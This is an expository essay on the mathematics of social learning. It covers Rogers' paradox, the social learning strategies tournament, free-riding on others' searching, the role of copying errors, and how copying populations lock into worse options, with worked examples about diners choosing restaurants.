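Rogers suggested that agents might weigh the quality of information before copying, but this helps less than one would think. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 agents. The best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each time step. A search succeeds about two times in three, and agents with the right behaviour are more likely to survive and pass on their way of learning. When agents learn only by searching, 58% have the right behaviour in the long run. Adding an AI system that learns from the whole population and that anyone can copy without penalty left the figure at 58%.

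They then made the AI system unavailable whenever an agent could expect to do better by searching. Agents relied on it much less, but the long-run figure did not change. This makes sense because the rule only prevents copying that is worse than searching, and in Rogers' equilibrium copying does as well as searching.

The figure did rise when agents checked the answer they had copied from the AI system and searched for themselves if it was wrong. The idea comes from Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007). *Critical social learning* proposed learners that copy first and turn to individual learning only when the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Such a learner always does better than a pure copier and typically better than a pure searcher. The strategy is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that once a population has adopted it, no rare alternative can spread. Enquist and colleagues name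 three exceptions: very unreliable copying, a very changeable environment, and copying that costs much more than searching. In the simulations of Collins and colleagues, the advantage also shrank as the world changed faster.

Critical learners escape the paradox because they search only when the copy has failed. Somebody still searches whenever the old information goes out of date, but each search now lowers the population's payoff by less. Le's version shows that free-riding still survives. With a checking cost of 0.05, a quick calculation shows that a person who checks does better than one who searches from scratch, and the population settles on a mixture of people who check and people who ask and trust the answer. As in Rogers' model, the people who trust free-ride on the others until both groups do equally well, but now this happens at a payoff of 0.93 instead of 0.70. With a search cost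 of 0.3, critical learning has this advantage only if the checking cost is below 0.21.

These results depend on agents being able to tell a bad copy from a good one and still search when they need to. Collins and colleagues also tried a version in which every use of the AI system lowers an agent's own chance of a successful search by a tenth. The long-run outcome was worse than for critical learners whose skills stay intact. When agents could also copy other humans, which reduced their payoff more but preserved their skills, they gradually switched to doing so and the population recovered.

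*Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* reaches a similar result in a different way. In a more complex environment, learners with limited cognitive resources can combine copying with searching, and copying then evolves and raises average fitness.

### The social learning strategies tournament

Rogers' snerdwumps have two ways of learning and cannot choose when to use each. A real agent could combine them in many ways, and theorists had analysed only a few. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) describes a computer tournament, with a first prize of €10,000, that Rendell and colleagues including Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda held to test many more combinations.

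The tournament was a restless bandit with 100 arms. Payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so most were small and a few were large, and each arm's payoff changed with a set probability per round. In every round, an agent made one of three moves. Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random arm the agent didn't yet know. Observe showed, with some error, an arm another agent was using and its payoff. Exploit meant using a known arm, and only this move earned anything, so an agent earned nothing in a round it spent learning.

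Agents died with probability 1/50 per round. A surviving agent's offspring replaced each agent that died, and agents with higher average lifetime payoffs were more likely to be the parent. Offspring normally inherited the parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation.

The organisers received 104 entries. Each first played every other in pairs, and the ten best then competed all at once under a wide range of conditions. Pairwise scores ran from 0.02 to 0.89. The two traits most strongly associated with a high score were learning mostly by Observe and avoiding long periods of learning before first using an arm. Good strategies also spent few rounds learning overall, and concentrated these just after payoffs dropped, when a change in the environment had made old knowledge useless.

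The winner, discountmachine, came from Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. When it learned, it almost always used Observe. It also discounted old information. If an arm paid *w* when the agent last learned about it, *i* rounds ago, the strategy estimated its present payoff as

*w*(1 − *p*_est)^*i* + *w*_est(1 − (1 − *p*_est)^*i*),

where *p*_est is the estimated chance per round that an arm's payoff changes and *w*_est is the estimated average payoff of all arms. Suppose an arm paid 20, the average is 2, and payoffs change with probability 0.1 per round. By our calculation, the arm is worth about 12.6 after five rounds and only 4.2 after twenty. The agent can then compare this with what it might get by learning something new. The runner-up, intergeneration, used the same formula and also relied almost entirely on copying.

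This surprised the organisers and their expert committee. Theorists had usually explained copying by assuming that searching takes more time or effort, but in the tournament Innovate and Observe each took one round. In the pairwise stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it saw an arm that it already knew. When Rendell and colleagues altered discountmachine so that it learned only by Innovate, it finished last among the ten finalists. The altered version could establish itself against the original only when payoffs changed with a probability of about 50% per round.

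Copying won because an agent that knows several arms uses the best one, so anybody who watches it sees an arm that has already beaten some others. The agents being watched do this filtering without trying to help anyone. If payoffs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the average payoff is 1 for a random arm, 1.5 for the best of two and about 2.3 for the best of five (our calculation). Copying did poorly in altered simulations where copiers couldn't benefit from the filtering.

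The filter explains why a copier does well among agents who know several arms, but not where those arms come from. The most useful result on this comes from Rendell and colleagues, who filled a population with one strategy at a time and measured the average payoff. The better a strategy had done in the tournament, the lower the average payoff when every agent used it. When all the strategies played together, the average payoff was lower than some of the lower-ranking strategies achieved alone. Rendell calls the heavy copiers' effect parasitic. The copiers relied on discoveries made by agents who innovated, and as they outbred these agents, they reduced the supply of discoveries. In a population of pure copiers, new arms came in only through copying mistakes.

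Competition favors the strategy that can survive on the least searching by other agents, which is not necessarily the one that benefits the population most. Rendell compares this to the ecological rule that when species compete for one resource, the winner is the one that can survive when that resource is scarcest. Here the resource is other agents' searches.

More copying does not always lower the average payoff. Among the ten finalists, populations that did more of their learning by copying had slightly higher average payoffs (a correlation of 0.16). Among poorly performing strategies, the correlation was −0.71. Strategies that copied at the right moments and dropped outdated information could copy a lot without hurting the group, at least while others were innovating. But the 0.16 correlation is weak, and it comes from mixed populations in which some strategies searched quite a lot.

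*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a later tournament, with 51 entries, that found the same conflict over improving an arm. The tournament added a move, Refine, that raised the payoff of an arm the agent already knew, and anyone who copied the arm also got the improvement. Improved arms benefited everyone, but the agent who spent a round refining one usually gained less than the round was worth. Strategies that refined only when the gain was likely to exceed the loss did best in populations where little had been improved yet. One of them, called modes, refined only in old age, when an agent had little future payoff to lose. Once the arms were highly improved, a strategy that observed once and then used the same arm for life could invade.

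### The rate that diners would choose

The tournament identifies the winner among 104 strategies, but it doesn't measure how far actual copying would exceed the best rate. The restaurant town is simple enough that we can calculate this exactly. Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori worked out what each agent earns when copying rates can differ between agents. The rules are as before, with success rates *q_I* for searching and *q_O* for copying, and a closing rate *q_C*.

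Let one diner copy at rate *p*, and let *S* be the sum of all diners' probabilities of searching, her own included. (In a town of 100 where everyone copies 72% of the time, *S* is 28.) Written in these terms, the share of time in which she knows the good restaurant is

*w* = (*q_I* + (*q_O* − *q_I*)*p* − *q_O* · *p* · *P*(0)) / (*a* + *q_I* + (*q_O* − *q_I*)*p*),

where *P*(0) = *a* / (*a* + *q_I* · *S*) is the share of time in which nobody knows it, and *a* = *q_C* / (1 − *q_C*/*N*) is the closing rate with a small correction for population size. The first two terms on top give her chance of success on a turn if there were always somebody to copy. The third takes away the copying attempts that she wastes when there is nobody. The other diners affect her only through *S*. Nakayama and colleagues call *w* her fitness.

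They first found that the paradox comes back if each agent must either always search or always copy, as in Rogers' model. In the town of 100, with the same values as before (*q_I* = 0.1, *q_O* = 1, *q_C* = 0.3), a searcher knows the good restaurant 25% of the time whatever the others do. By our calculation from their formulas, a copier knows it 59% of the time if there are ten searchers, 31% if there are two, and 19% if there is only one. So agents do better by switching from searching to copying until only one or two searchers are left, and by then most of the advantage of copying has gone.

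Now every diner can choose any copying rate between 0 and 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. Nakayama and colleagues prove that there is exactly one, that all agents copy at the same rate in it, and that this rate is evolutionarily stable. They call the group-best rate Pareto optimal, because nobody can then gain by copying more or less unless somebody else loses. When *N*(*q_O* − *q_I*) is greater than *a* + *q_O*, agents do best at the group-best rate, worse at the Nash rate, and worst if they only search. Otherwise copying isn't worth it, and all three payoffs are equal. In the town of 100, where a search succeeds 10% of the time, the condition holds once a copy succeeds 10.5% of the time.

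We calculated the following from their formulas. Searching alone gives about 25% in each of these towns.

| Diners | Group-best copying rate | Informed at that rate | Nash copying rate | Informed at that rate | Searchers (*S*) at the Nash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 42% | 0.71 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 65% | 0.965 | 41% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 73% | 0.996 | 42% | 3.6 |

In the town of 100, self-interest cuts the number of searchers from the group-best 28 to between three and four. The chance that nobody knows a good restaurant rises from 10% to 46%.

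Suppose everyone copies at the group-best rate and one diner decides never to search again. Her share of time at the good restaurant rises from 64.7% to 69.4%. Each of the other 99 diners loses about 0.06 of a percentage point, too little to notice, but together they lose 6.0 points, more than the 4.7 she gains (all our calculations). Every other diner can also stop searching, and stopping remains attractive until the town has lost more than a third of its good dinners.

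Nakayama and colleagues (2020) showed that agents can reach the equilibrium without working it out. If each agent keeps moving her copying rate towards the one that would earn her the most given what the others are doing, the population always ends up at the Nash rate. In another version, agents don't need to know the others' rates, because each responds only to how her own income changes when she copies a little more or less. Numerical runs of this version also ended at the Nash rate. Both results assume that agents adjust their rates slowly enough for the population to settle between changes. People may, however, care about the group. When the researchers paid three human players by their group's total, the players copied at close to the group-best rate.

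### Why a bigger town doesn't help

A large enough population was safe at a fixed copying rate, but the table shows that this is no longer true when agents choose their own rates. A town of 1,000 has hardly more searchers at equilibrium than a town of ten. As the population grows without limit, *S* approaches 3.6, and nobody knows a good restaurant 45% of the time. The gap between the share of informed diners at equilibrium and at the group-best rate widens as the town grows, with the shares approaching 42% and 77%.

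A diner decides whether to search by how long she would otherwise wait for somebody else to find the place. That wait depends on how many others are searching and hardly at all on the town's population. Once three or four people are searching, the wait is short enough that nobody else wants to join them. A discovery is worth the same to the person who makes it in a town of 100 or a town of 1,000, although it is worth ten times as much to the larger town as a whole.

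Copying always works when somebody knows the restaurant, and searching works only one time in ten, but self-interested diners still search occasionally because there is often nobody to copy. When a diner at the Nash rate has no restaurant, we calculate that nobody else in town has one either on 78% of turns, compared with 27% at the group-best rate. A successful search then saves her several rounds of waiting, while searching when she could have copied usually loses her only one round. So it is worth searching about one turn in 28. The incentive is extremely weak, though, since she would lose less than a hundredth of a percentage point by never searching. In the model, a search only uses up a turn. If diners also had to pay for a bad dinner, they would search even less.

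Diners at the Nash rate do much better than Rogers' snerdwumps because they can mix copying and searching. In Rogers' model, an individual who wants to search must give up copying entirely, and few find that worthwhile. A diner who copies almost all the time can add an occasional search and lose very little, so more searching survives. Nakayama and colleagues therefore present their result as a solution to Rogers' paradox, which it is in the sense that 41% is well above 25%.

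But the town is still an echo chamber by both definitions. A very large population with the same copying rate of 0.965 would have 76% of its diners informed, so the town reaches little more than half of Mori and colleagues' benchmark. It also meets Mori and Nakayama's definition, because it copies more than the group-best rate and earns 36% less than it would at that rate. Rogers asked whether copying leaves a population better off than no copying, and a town can pass that test while losing most of what copying could have given it.

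Critical social learning can prevent free-riding if diners give up nothing by searching after a failed copy. The earlier rule, in which every diner copies first and searches if the copy fails, is a version of it, and it had 75% of the town informed. Nobody has a reason to free-ride under that rule, but only because the search comes in the same turn as the failed copy. Suppose it took up the diner's next turn instead. If the other 99 diners are all searching, one of them will almost certainly have found the new restaurant by then, so she does better to wait and copy again. The others can reason the same way, and then nobody searches.

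## What copying errors do

Even if everyone in a town waits for someone else to search for new restaurants, they can still find one by accident. A diner who asks a neighbour for a good place and gets the name wrong may end up somewhere nobody has tried. The other two kinds of copying error don't help the town in the same way.

### Three kinds of error

A copy may simply fail, as when the neighbour's tip is out of date, and then the copier loses a turn and the town learns nothing new. Mori and colleagues estimate that if agents copy what others did a round earlier, a copy succeeds with probability about e^(−2*q_C*), which is 55% in the town of 100. By our calculation, this lowers the share of informed diners from 65% to 53% at a copying rate of 0.72. The share of time when nobody knows a good restaurant stays at 10%, because copying can't end that state.

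The copier may instead misread the payoff, for example because the neighbour exaggerates. She then goes to the right restaurant with the wrong expectation, and her first dinner there corrects it. If the neighbour understates how good the restaurant is, she may not go at all.

Finally, the copier may end up with a different option from the one she observed. This hurts her on average, because she swaps a restaurant that somebody chose to return to for one that nobody recommended. But it is the only one of the three errors that can introduce an option no one knows.

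Rendell's tournament included the last two errors. A misread payoff was off by a random amount. A copier who got the wrong option learned a random one of the 99 arms she had not observed, but believed it paid what she had seen. An agent who saw an arm pay 20 and copied the wrong one therefore expected 20 from it, which gave her a good reason to try it.

Such a trial usually turns up an arm worse than the observed one. By our calculation, if the observed agent was using the best of five arms, a random arm beats it only about one time in six. The copier loses little, though, because she can still use every arm she already knew. If she already knew the observed arm, as was often the case in the tournament, she loses nothing, because an accurate copy would have taught her nothing and a mistake can show her a new arm.

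### Errors in the tournament

The organisers varied both error rates in the final stage, and the rankings barely changed. Strategies that relied heavily on copying still did well when half of all copies picked up the wrong arm, or when the observed payoffs were too noisy to be useful. The filtering described earlier works even when copiers can't see what others earn.

Removing the wrong-option error had a larger effect, but only on some populations. Three of the ten finalists, including the winner and the runner-up, learned only by copying. When Rendell filled a population with any one of these three and set the error to zero, the agents could not maintain their payoffs. When all ten finalists played together without the error, the winner and runner-up kept their places because other strategies were still finding new options.

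Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) report in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that removing the error also changed the correlation between copying and average payoff among the finalists, from 0.16 to −0.30. They call the new correlation strongly negative, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in payoffs. The single-strategy populations are better evidence, because only the error rate changed in them.

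### What copiers know and what they do

The 2011 follow-up also distinguished the arms a population knew from the arms it used. An arm counted as known if at least one of the 100 agents remembered it, and as used if at least one was exploiting it. Rendell and colleagues measured how many arms were known and used, how evenly agents were spread across them, and how many rounds in a row each arm stayed known or in use.

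Researchers first reran the final stage with the ten finalists under varied conditions. Once copying made up more than about 70% of learning, the population usually knew all 100 arms but used few of them, and most agents used the same one or two. The population remembered arms for a very long time, sometimes hundreds of generations, but the arms in use lost their popularity within about a lifetime.

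Rendell and colleagues give two reasons why heavy copiers know more despite searching less. More copying means more copying errors, which bring in new arms. It also means that more agents remember each arm, so an arm survives the death of the agent who found it. The limit of 100 arms could explain some of the effect, so they also ran simulations with 10,000. Copying could still increase the number of known arms, but only up to a point short of pure copying. With pure copying and no errors, the number of known arms fell to almost zero.

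They then ran each finalist alone with one kind of error changed. Without wrong-option errors, populations knew and used fewer arms, and they kept using the same arms for about twice as long on average (seven times as long for some strategies). When payoff readings were useless, populations knew and used more arms, because agents were less able to agree on the best one. Misreading payoffs therefore helps maintain variety, although it can't introduce an arm that nobody has.

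Populations used about as many arms when half the copies were wrong as when only a few were. They used fewer arms only when copying had no errors.

These populations are more resilient than the restaurant town because their agents remember several arms. When the favourite declines, they can switch to another arm they know, whereas the agents of Mori and colleagues remember only one. But an arm counts as known even if its remembered payoff is long out of date, so a population that knows all 100 arms may still be unable to tell which are good.

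### An error is an unplanned search

In the one-good-arm model, wrong-option errors can replace searching. Suppose nobody in the town ever searches, but each copy lands on a random option with probability *e*. The following argument is our own.

An accurate copy happens with probability 1 − *e* and succeeds with probability *q_O* if anybody knows the good restaurant. An error happens with probability *e*, and a random option is good with probability *q_I*, the same as for a search. An uninformed diner's turn therefore ends in a successful copy with probability

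*A* = (1 − *e*) · *q_O*

and in a discovery with probability

*B* = *e* · *q_I*.

A town without errors that copies at rate *p* = 1 − *e* has these same values of *A* and *B*. The model depends only on *A*, *B*, the population size and the closing rate, so the two towns behave identically.

The earlier table for the town of 100 therefore also applies to errors, with *e* in place of 1 − *p*. An error rate of 10% leaves 58% of the diners informed, and the best error rate is 28%.

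If diners also search on purpose, their discoveries add to those made through copying errors, so a town with copying rate *p* and error rate *e* behaves like an error-free town with copying rate *p*(1 − *e*). Free-riding leads self-interested diners in the town of 100 to settle at a copying rate of 0.965. If 2% of their copies go wrong, they can search a little less on purpose, leaving 41% informed, as before. The town gains only when the error rate is above 3.5%. Everyone then copies all the time, and errors lead to more searching than the diners would have chosen. With an unavoidable error rate of 10%, the 58% who are informed do much better than they would if everyone copied perfectly.

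Copying errors help only if people can't avoid making them. If one diner learned to copy perfectly while the other 99 kept making mistakes, her share of time at the good restaurant would rise from 58.0% to 59.0%. That is a small incentive to copy carefully, but it is the same incentive that makes people stop searching.

### Where the equivalence fails

The calculation assumes that copying errors still happen when nobody knows a good restaurant. That is reasonable if diners copy neighbours who are eating somewhere mediocre. But if they copy only people they see doing well, nobody in such a town copies anyone, so no errors occur and the town never finds a good restaurant.

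To help, errors must also lead people to untried options. A diner who confuses two popular restaurants doesn't try anything new. If half of all errors are of this kind, a 10% error rate leaves 47% of the diners informed instead of 58%, about the same share as with a 5% error rate. Many real mistakes probably stay close to what people already do, since we tend to confuse things that are similar.

The most important condition for copying errors to help is that agents keep an option when it turns out well and drop it when it doesn't. Suppose diners instead copied a random neighbour every round and ignored how good the food was. If a share *x* of them is at the good restaurant now, the expected share next round is (1 − *e*) · *x* + *e* · *q_I*. For any error rate above zero, the expected share settles at *x* = *q_I*, or 10%, the same as if diners chose at random.

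### Ants that get lost

Biologists studying ants had a similar idea decades before the tournament. When an ant finds food, it recruits others from the nest, but many never arrive. *Les erreurs dans la communication chez les fourmis* (Deneubourg, Verhaeghe and Pasteels, 1981) reports that in the species *Tetramorium impurum*, only 10 to 20% of recruits reach the food. The rest wander over the foraging area, where they may find something else.

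In Deneubourg and colleagues' model, a fixed amount of food is divided among several sources on an arc around the nest, and recruitment starts towards the middle one. The recruits scatter around their target in a bell curve. Those that miss either get lost or find another source and start recruiting to it. Deneubourg and colleagues measured how long the colony took to collect all the food.

The fastest colonies were neither perfectly accurate nor very inaccurate. The best amount of scatter was smaller when food was more plentiful. Accurate species did better when food was in a few places, and inaccurate ones did better when it was spread out, which makes sense because a lost ant is more likely to come upon food that is in many places. Deneubourg, Pasteels and Verhaeghe (1983) later asked whether such inaccuracy is a "strategy of errors".

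Lost ants meet the conditions that the restaurant calculation requires, because they reach places where no ant is feeding and recruit only when they find food. In the model, only the colony's total counts, so it doesn't matter that a lost recruit gets nothing. A diner whose mistake helps the town still bears the loss personally.

### Skills that get worse

Errors look much more harmful when the thing copied is a difficult skill. The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models *N* learners who all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most of them fall short. A typical learner ends up worse than the model by an amount *α*, but results vary, with a spread *β*, and a few learners surpass the person they copied. The next generation copies the best of these. If errors follow a particular skewed distribution, the Gumbel, average skill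 changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the average loss from copying. The second is the gain from having more learners, since a larger group is more likely to include a lucky one. Skill improves only if *N* is larger than exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577). By our calculation, a skill with *α*/*β* = 8 needs about 1,700 learners, so it improves with 4,000 and deteriorates with 1,000. An easier skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620, so it would improve in both populations.

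Henrich uses this model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while the Australians across the strait had hundreds more. The Tasmanians had used bone tools for thousands of years, but these became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Simple stone tools improved somewhat over the same period, as the model predicts for skills that are easy to copy.

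Some archaeologists reply that the Tasmanians gave up these tools for good reasons. One has argued that grease and ochre protected the skin from the cold better than clothing did. Henrich answers that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and still used bone tools, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen objects that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how selectively people learn. By our calculation, both assumptions matter a great deal. If learners copy a random person instead of the best one, the ln *N* term disappears and hard skills deteriorate in a population of any size. If errors follow a bell curve instead of a Gumbel distribution, going from 1,000 to 4,000 learners raises the best result by about 0.4 standard deviations instead of 1.1.

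The evidence from other societies is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools, but they noted that earlier tests had given conflicting results. Headcount may also be the wrong measure. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that a population can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from the same person, as Henrich's learners do.

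In Henrich's model, the average loss *α* lowers skill, but the spread *β* raises it, and Henrich credits lucky errors and occasional experiments with much of the improvement in technology. If the spread doubled while the average loss stayed the same, the skill that needed 1,700 learners would need only about 30. The main difference from the restaurant town is that an apprentice who has learned to make a poor fishhook may not know how to make a better one, whereas a diner can leave a bad restaurant for another the next week.

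### When errors help

Copying errors help most when a population has narrowed to a few options. In the town of 100, if nobody searches, a 10% error rate raises the informed share from 0% to 58%. If diners copy at 0.72, the rate that is best for the group, the same error rate lowers the informed share from 64.7% to 64.2%, because the town already has enough searchers.

For copying errors to help, people must also be able to discard a bad result without much harm. A diner who gets a restaurant's name wrong loses one evening, but someone who makes the same kind of mistake about which mushrooms are safe to eat may die before they can correct it.

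A population can tolerate more copying errors if its members remember what they knew before. Suppose diners have no memory and choose a restaurant each round by copying someone, and that they are 1.2 times as likely to copy a customer of a newly found better restaurant as to copy anyone else. While that restaurant has few customers, their number is multiplied each round by about 1.2 · (1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of copies that go wrong, so it grows only if fewer than one copy in six goes wrong (our calculation). Above that error rate, the town keeps finding better restaurants and losing them. Agents in the tournament could tolerate far more errors, because a mistaken copy added an option to their memory without erasing the good ones.

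## When a copying population settles on the worse option

The simplest setting for lock-in is a town with two restaurants of fixed quality, one better than the other, where diners choose only by copying one another. Eventually, every diner eats at the same restaurant, which may be the worse one.

### Why copying alone can't undo a consensus

Suppose diners choose between two restaurants each round, and a diner who didn't enjoy her meal copies a randomly chosen diner the next time. If everyone eats at the worse restaurant, she can only copy someone who eats there, so she goes back. She may dislike every meal and still never try the better one.

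Mathematicians call such a state absorbing, meaning that the process can enter it but never leave. The state where everyone eats at the better restaurant is absorbing too. Mixed states are temporary in a finite town, because there is always some chance that enough people in a row will switch the same way to empty one restaurant, and eventually this happens.

Copying can lead everyone to the same restaurant even when the restaurants are equally good. Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy study copiers who reconsider their choice with a fixed probability at each opportunity in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020). With two equally good options, each option's chance of winning equals its initial share of users, and the time until everyone agrees grows in proportion to the population. If one option is better, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population. By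 our calculation from their formulas, 10,000 diners who start evenly split and reconsider after half of their dinners need about 14,000 rounds to agree on one of two equal restaurants. If diners at one restaurant reconsider after 55% of dinners instead, agreement takes fewer than 200 rounds.

### The chance that the better option takes over

Suppose *i* of the *N* diners eat at the better restaurant. This number rises by one when an unhappy diner from the worse restaurant copies someone from the better one, and falls by one when the reverse happens. Both events require diners from different restaurants to meet, and the number of possible meetings, *i*(*N* − *i*), is the same for both. The ratio of their probabilities, *g*, therefore depends only on how often each restaurant disappoints. If 55% of dinners disappoint at the worse restaurant and 50% at the better one, then *g* = 0.55/0.50 =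 1.1, so each time *i* changes, it is 1.1 times as likely to rise as to fall.

Let *u_i* be the probability that the better restaurant ends up with everybody, starting from *i* diners. The next change raises *i* with probability *g*/(1 + *g*) and lowers it with probability 1/(1 + *g*), so

*u_i* = (*g* · *u*_(*i*+1) + *u*_(*i*−1)) / (1 + *g*).

Rearranging gives

*u*_(*i*+1) − *u_i* = (*u_i* − *u*_(*i*−1)) / *g*.

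Each additional initial diner therefore adds 1/*g* times as much to the chance of takeover as the one before. Since *u*_0 = 0, adding up the first *i* steps gives something proportional to 1 − *g*^(−*i*). Since *u_N* = 1, the full formula is

*u_i* = (1 − *g*^(−*i*)) / (1 − *g*^(−*N*)).

This is also a gambler's chance of winning *N* coins before going broke, starting with *i* coins and making slightly favourable bets. It is the standard result for the Moran process, a model of how a mutant gene spreads, which dates from 1958 according to *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024).

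With *g* = 1.1, we calculate the following.

| Diners (*N*) | At the better restaurant initially (*i*) | Chance that everyone ends up at the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 38% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 91% |

A larger town settles on the better restaurant much more reliably if the same share of its diners starts there. But if only one person has discovered it, the size of the town hardly matters. Most discoveries fail within a few rounds, because the discoverer has one disappointing dinner and copies somebody else before anybody has copied her. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) gives the chance that a new option with a single user takes over as 1 − 1/*g* in the limit of a large population, where *g* is how many times as likely the option is to gain a user as to lose one. This chance is 9% for *g* = 1.1 and only 50% for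 *g* = 2.

A copying population also often settles on the worse option when the difference between the options is small. With *g* = 1.01, 100 diners who start evenly split end up at the worse restaurant 38% of the time, the same as ten diners with *g* = 1.1. This probability depends almost entirely on *N* times the logarithm of *g*, so when the advantage is a tenth as large, it takes about ten times as many diners to keep the probability the same.

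### Copiers who test before they switch

The same formula applies to agents who try an option before adopting it. Su, Zubeldia and Lynch (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option on Graphs, Using Bounded Local Memory*, study a bandit in which arm *k* pays 1 with probability *p_k* and 0 otherwise. An agent remembers only which arm she prefers. When her turn comes, she asks a random neighbour for their preferred arm, pulls it once, and adopts it if it pays. An agent who tries the best arm is therefore *p*_1/*p*_2 times as likely to adopt it as an agent who tries the second best, and this ratio replaces *g* in the formula.

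If everyone has the same number of neighbours and no group is cut off from the rest, a population in which *i* agents initially prefer the best arm will eventually all prefer it with probability at least 1 − (*p*_1/*p*_2)^(−*i*). With payoff probabilities of *p*_1 = 0.8 and *p*_2 = 0.4, ten initial users give at least a 99.9% chance. Earlier work cited by Su and colleagues proved that a lone agent with limited memory can never be sure to end up pulling only the best arm. The group succeeds because the number of users of each arm serves as a shared record of how well it has paid.

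But the record can't include an arm that nobody prefers. Su and colleagues therefore let agents without a preference sometimes pick an arm at random. If nobody prefers the best arm at the start, but a reasonable share of a large group has no preference, enough of them will find it this way. Once everyone has a preference, the random picks stop, and if everyone prefers an inferior arm by then, the group keeps it forever.

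### Conformist copying

Now suppose the diners are conformists, who copy popular choices more than proportionally. The chance that one of them chooses a restaurant is proportional to its share of users raised to a power *a* greater than 1, and multiplied by *g* for the better one. If the better restaurant has a share *s* of a very large town, its share in the next round is

*s*′ = *g* · *s*^*a* / (*g* · *s*^*a* + (1 − *s*)^*a*).

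It is easier to work with the odds, *o* = *s*/(1 − *s*), because the formula becomes *o*′ = *g* · *o*^*a*. The odds stay the same when *o*^(*a*−1) = 1/*g*, which corresponds to a share of

*s** = 1 / (1 + *g*^(1/(*a*−1))).

The better restaurant gains diners every round until it has everyone if its starting share is above *s**, and loses them until it has none if its share is below. With *g* = 2 and *a* = 2, the threshold is one third. By our calculation, a better restaurant that starts with 36% of the diners has 44% after two rounds and 96% after five. One that starts with 30% has 21% after two rounds and less than half a percent after five. These are the thresholds for other values of *g* and *a*.

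| Advantage of the better option | *a* = 1.1 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1.1 | 28% | 45% | 48% | 49% |
| *g* = 2 | 0.1% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| *g* = 10 | almost 0 | 1% | 9% | 24% |

Mild conformity (*a* = 1.1) does little harm if the better option is twice as good, but it keeps an option that is only 10% better from spreading unless that option already has more than a quarter of the users. As *a* approaches 1, this threshold approaches zero, and the model becomes the proportional copying of the previous sections. With very strong conformity, the threshold approaches one half, as in Boyd and Richerson's conformist model, where merit has no influence. A later section covers experiments on how conformist people are.

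Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found such a threshold with a rule that people could easily follow. A diner who reconsiders asks two random people where they eat and goes with the majority of the three, counting herself. She leaves the worse restaurant only if both of them eat at the better one, so the flow towards the better restaurant is proportional to *q*_0 · (1 − *s*) · *s*², where *q*_0 is the chance that a diner at the worse restaurant reconsiders. The flow back is proportional to *q*_1 · *s* · (1 − *s*)². The two flows balance at *s* = *q*_1/(*q*_0 + *q*_1), or 1/(1 + *g*), the same threshold as with *a* = 2. With *q*_0 = 1 and *q*_1 = 0.6, the threshold is 37.5%.

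They also give an exact formula for a finite population, which shows that a larger town can be worse off. Suppose 30% of the diners start at the better restaurant. By our calculation, it takes over with probability 28% in a town of ten, about 6% in a town of 100 and less than one in a million in a town of 1,000. A small town can cross the threshold by luck, but random fluctuations in a large town are usually too small for that. With a single discoverer among 100 majority copiers, the better option takes over with probability less than one in 10^20, compared with 40% under proportional copying with the same advantage.

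### A little exploration

Now suppose the diners have a small exploration rate *μ*, meaning that in each round, each diner ignores the others with probability *μ* and picks one of the two restaurants at random. (Copying errors that lead to a random option have the same effect.) No state is permanent any more, because even when everyone eats at the worse restaurant, someone still tries the better one now and then.

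How long does a town of proportional copiers stay at the worse restaurant? Each round, on average *N* · *μ*/2 diners try the better one, and each of them starts a takeover with the probability of a single discoverer, *u*_1. The average wait until a discovery that will spread is therefore about

2 / (*N* · *μ* · *u*_1) rounds.

This estimate treats each discovery separately. That works when exploration is rare, because a newly discovered option then usually takes over the population or disappears before the next discovery. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) argues this for mutations.

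For 100 diners with *g* = 1.1 and *μ* = 0.001, the wait is about 220 rounds, and the takeover adds another hundred or so. If people eat out once a week, the town takes about six years to switch to the better restaurant. In a town of ten with the same exploration rate, the wait is about 1,350 rounds, or 26 years. A single discoverer has a better chance of starting a takeover there, but there are only a tenth as many people to make discoveries.

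Exploration can also take the town back to the worse restaurant. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) uses a theorem by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof. If exploration is very rare, the theorem lets us treat a population's long-run behaviour as a process that jumps directly between states in which everyone makes the same choice. The jump to the better restaurant is *g*^(*N*−1) times as likely as the jump back. With *g* = 1.1, that is about 2.4 times as likely for ten diners and 12,500 times for 100. A town of ten therefore spends about 30% of its time at the worse restaurant, and a town of 100 spends less than 0.01%.

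The theorem in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* covers only the limit of very rare exploration. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) gives a practical condition, which is that all the diners are nearly always at the same restaurant if *μN* is much smaller than 1. With more exploration, each restaurant always has some diners, and the losses from exploring become noticeable.

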